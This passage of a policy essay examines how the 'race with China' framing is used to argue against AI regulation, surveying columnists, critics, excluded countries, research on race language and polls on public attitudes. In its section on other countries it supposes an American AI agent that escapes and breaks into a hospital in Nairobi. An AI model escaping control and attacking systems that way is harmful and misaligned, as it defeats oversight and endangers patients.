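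Companies were using this argument long before ChatGPT. According to Transformer, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting technology such as facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones. When the White House asked for comments on its AI plan in 2025, OpenAI's reply mentioned China more than 30 times and in every policy proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data. Copyright has little to do with the catastrophes columnists describe. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that people in Washington know the tactic: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

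Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* (2026) accuses the government and large technology companies of using fear of China to win public support for new data centres. That may be true of some of them, but Biden's officials worried about China at least as much as Trump's, yet they wrote the safety-reporting order that Trump rescinded. So fear of China doesn't lead to one particular remedy, though it makes some easier to defend. A politician can justify almost any measure by saying it will help beat China, but a rule that slows an American company needs a longer explanation.

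China may have a similar problem. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper on how security arguments weaken AI rules, reports that scholars see the same race framing in Chinese regulation, which stays permissive to give domestic firms an edge. The paper also says that Washington rejects a global pause or strict caps on frontier models on the grounds that authoritarian competitors would ignore them. If each government uses the other's light rules to justify its own, both can end up with weaker rules than either would have chosen alone.

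### Writers with other culprits

Other writers in the same period discussed AI disasters without basing their arguments on a contest between two states. They blamed different people, mostly in their own countries.

In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, computer scientist Cal Newport blames the AI companies. He doubts that today's methods will lead to superintelligence, but argues that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race to build it will care less about the damage they do along the way. He is referring to the race that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly believe they are running.

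Friedman and The New York Times's editorial board drew lessons about China from Anthropic's Mythos, but the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman used it to argue that the public had not been paying attention, and he put much of the blame on journalists. In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, he complained that no major news site put Mythos on its front page the day it was announced, and that The Guardian gave more prominence to a magazine cover with Anna Wintour and Meryl Streep.

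*The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in Noema in December 2025, argues that talk of human extinction draws attention and money away from people whom AI already harms, while laws on working conditions and surveillance fall behind. If fear of China crowds out concern about loss of control, fear of superintelligence may also crowd out concern about these harms. The criticism applies to nearly everyone else in this debate, and none of the twelve pieces in the table makes lost jobs or surveillance at work its main danger.

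In an opinion piece for the Irish outlet The Journal, Jason O'Sullivan takes the risk of extinction seriously but also worries about who would suffer first. He expects powerful people to use AI for their own gain and to leave the poorest and most vulnerable "as collateral damage". He blames greed and ego, and mentions Beijing only in passing.

These writers help show that many of the decisions belong to governments at home and a few companies. Parliaments can update labour law without consulting China, for example. The writers offer less help with a model that somebody in another country has already published.

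### Countries and people with no say

Aditya Vashistha, who leads the Global AI Initiative at Cornell University, published a guest essay in TIME two days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. In *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, Vashistha (2026) objects that the rest of the world has little say in how companies build and test AI or how governments control it.

The table supports him, since none of the twelve pieces gives a third country a leading part. Kissinger and Allison's agency would need other members, and Friedman's third working group would recruit other governments, but only after the United States and China had designed the system. Schmidt, Ferguson and Klaassen discuss other countries more than most. They explain how a country that uses foreign models, chips and cloud services comes to depend on its suppliers, even if nobody threatens it, but they still treat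 other countries mainly as customers.

Those countries bear some of the burden. Washington's chip rule of November 2026, for example, requires extra licences for sales to Malaysia and Singapore. UTS (2025), an article from the University of Technology Sydney, predicted this sort of pressure, warning that countries would have to choose "not just which chips they buy, but whose rules they follow". In their September agreement, Washington and Beijing promised to warn each other, but nothing in it would oblige either government to tell Kenya if an American AI agent escaped and broke into a hospital in Nairobi.

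A country that cannot win the AI race may also see its interests differently. An American columnist who assumes that allies want what Washington wants would miss this. Aspen Digital's *Strategic Reorientation on AI Competition with China* (2025), which reports on discussions in Britain that included people from government and defence, states that Britain cannot outcompete China in AI. It warns against reducing the relationship to a "technology arms race" and passes on a suggestion that Britain look for common cause with China on AI safety.

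People in such countries seem to want shared rules more than Americans or Chinese do. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in which people in seven countries judged hypothetical AI policies with varying features. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules to national ones. Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference, although China and the United States are the two countries best placed to create international rules.

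Chinese citizens are also missing from most of the columns, which usually treat "China" as a government and a few companies. Wang (2026) argues in *The Missing Resistance in China’s AI Debate* that the debate in China is quiet because of "control, not consent". Columnists should therefore be careful about treating the lack of protest as evidence that the Chinese public is content with AI. The Chinese answers in the seven-country experiment also call for caution, since people who live under censorship may hesitate to criticize national rules.

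Bennett School (2026), a collection of essays from Cambridge, argues more broadly that talk of a race obscures the politics, economics and institutions that shape AI. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, say that the preoccupation with who is winning leaves basic questions unasked. They compare the reaction to DeepSeek's R1 with that to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957. Within days of R1's release, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told colleagues that people called it AI's "Sputnik moment". A senator who sees a new model that way will probably ask how to catch up before asking what the model is for.

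### What attention to China adds

Writers who look only at American companies may overlook open-weight models from abroad. A strict testing law in California would bind OpenAI and Anthropic, but a criminal in Ohio could still download a Chinese model. Foreign-affairs columnists have to think about this case because they write about what happens where one country's laws no longer apply.

Anyone who proposes a pause to readers of these columns also has to explain what happens if one country stops alone, a problem that even Bauschard, a critic of race talk, takes seriously. They have to say how long the pause could last, who else would join and how cheating would be detected. Much of the work on counting chips and monitoring data centres exists because people took those questions seriously. A proposal that treats AI only as a problem of corporate behaviour may be right about that behaviour and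 still fail because it doesn't answer them.

At its best, framing AI through US–China relations also leads writers to ask what the other side wants. Dugan retells a story about Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during much of the Vietnam War. Years later, a former Vietnamese enemy told McNamara that the theory behind the American war was wrong, because Vietnam had been resisting China for a thousand years and would never have been its pawn. Dugan thinks Americans are making a similar mistake when they assume that China wants superintelligence and that whoever builds it could easily control it. He is right to question what China wants, though he offers little evidence about Beijing's thinking.

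Schmidt, Ferguson and Klaassen also consider money, which writers on AI safety seldom discuss. In 2024 the United States spent about $881 billion on interest, more than the $874 billion it spent on defence. An expensive AI race may weaken a government in that position even if it wins. The Chinese editors who introduced the translation found this argument useful but warned readers that calling China an "empire" reflected Western bias.

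### Research on race language

Scholars worried about the language of an AI race before most columnists used it. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguish talk about a race from an actual race, and argue that either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They also look for other ways to describe AI development that might encourage cooperation. The paper does not measure whether race language has had these effects.

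Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in 2025 with "The Most Dangerous Fiction". In a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length, he argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. He says the strong version of the story, in which America and China race for global dominance, comes almost entirely from the West, and like Chan he thinks it misreads China. The race to AGI that does exist is mostly among companies headquartered in the United States.

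He calls the fiction dangerous because it could come true. If American officials act as though China is racing, Chinese officials may decide that they had better race. Transformer gives an example of how this might begin. Samm Sacks was in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI plan, which opens with the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a meeting there pointed out that this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for guardrails. The remark suggests how American language could weaken the people in Beijing whom Friedman would most like to strengthen. It doesn't show that Chinese policy changed, and Chinese companies had their own reasons to build stronger models.

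In a review of academic and policy writing about an "AI cold war", He and Heeks found that the idea spread largely because officials and policy pundits came to treat AI as a matter of national security, since the same technology has civilian and military uses. The critics they reviewed say the idea exaggerates China's abilities, serves technology firms and defence contractors, and encourages the military build-up it warns about. No one seems to have systematically measured how often newspapers describe AI as a race with China, or whether columns that do so recommend different remedies from those that don't.

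### Does race wording change people's minds?

The largest relevant experiment is from 2018, well before ChatGPT. The researchers preregistered their analysis and used a sample of 2,000 American adults that the polling firm YouGov had matched to the population (GovAI, 2019). GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports the part on an arms race.

1. Everyone read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning.
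2. The researchers divided people at random into four groups of about 500. One group read nothing more.
3. Each of the other groups read a short news article. One article urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China and quoted a national-security official. One warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war and quoted Elon Musk. One gave the same warning with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.
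4. Everyone then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some advantages.

The articles mostly made little difference, and the one that urged investment did not noticeably increase support for military AI. The article with Musk's warning was the exception, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 percent. The group that read about Hawking got the same warning of war but hardly changed its views, so the effect may have depended on the messenger or the exact wording. According to GovAI's *Appendix C*, about 12 to 14 percent of each group had no opinion or skipped the questions, so uneven dropout is unlikely to explain the result.

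Many people also saw no conflict between the two policies. Across the whole sample, views on military investment were almost uncorrelated with views on cooperation (−0.05). Many Americans apparently find it natural to want to compete and cooperate at once, as Friedman does.

Participants in the experiment answered questions about military spending and cooperation with China, but not about rules for AI companies. All four groups also first read that a race was beginning, so the experiment can compare different messages about a race but cannot show how race language affects people who would otherwise not have heard it.

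A poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, is more directly about regulation. At first, 66 percent of respondents preferred policies that limit rapid AI development, and 19 percent preferred policies that allow it. After considering the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 50 percent still preferred limits, and 33 percent wanted Americans to develop AI as quickly as possible. The 16-point drop in support for limits would be a large effect if the mention of China caused all of it, but the pollsters asked the same people twice and had no comparison group. Some people change their answers because a pollster asks again, or because they can guess which answer the new information is meant to produce.

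In other polls, people choose directly between stricter AI rules and keeping America's lead over China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research. A majority preferred stricter rules even when told that America might lose its lead to China. More Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, though by a smaller margin than among Democrats. In a survey by the same firm a year earlier, most voters had also supported keeping America's lead and slowing China down.

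A poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign had a similar result. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) notes that the campaign represents artists whose work AI threatens, so it had an interest in the answer. An earlier poll in TIME also found a large majority of voters sceptical of racing ahead without regulation to compete with China. The sponsors and questions vary, but even in the conservative poll, half of respondents still favoured limits after hearing a reason to change their minds. Mentioning China seems to weaken support for rules without turning most people against them.

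Fear of China may have more influence on whom people trust. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, surveyed 2,000 American adults for RAND in spring 2025. On a ten-point scale, 72 percent rated American leadership in AI at six or higher, and 78 percent rated the importance of monitoring the most capable systems in that range. Asked whom they would trust most to run such systems, more than half of those who chose an option picked a partnership, either among several countries or between government and business.

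People who worried more about Chinese leadership tended to favor national control. Each additional point of worry was associated with about 14 percent higher odds of choosing the American government, and 11 percent higher odds of choosing private firms, over "none of the above". Worry was not clearly associated with support for a partnership of several countries. Sargent and colleagues compared attitudes at a single point in time, so they cannot tell whether fear of China changes whom people trust. People who already trust the government might also be more likely to believe its warnings about China.

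Many readers come to a race-to-win column already believing that America is behind. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, found that 36 percent of Americans thought China was more advanced in developing AI, only 12 percent thought the United States was, and a third were not sure. American models were months ahead at the time. The mistake is older than ChatGPT, which makes it hard to blame on the columns. The 2018 survey had already found a slight lean in the same direction, with 52 percent rating China's AI research above average or best in the world and 46 percent rating America's that highly. The mistake could still help the race-to-win argument, since people who think they are losing have more reason to fear delay.

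No good experiment has yet tested whether describing AI development as a race with China lowers support for regulating AI companies, though one would be easy to run. Researchers could write two versions of a column about a dangerous model, identical except that one describes the race, and randomly assign each reader one version. They could then ask readers about safety tests, release limits and talks with Beijing. If the real effect were as large as the 16 points in the conservative poll, a study of about 300 readers would have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Detecting a five-point effect, which could still decide a close vote, would require about 3,100 readers.
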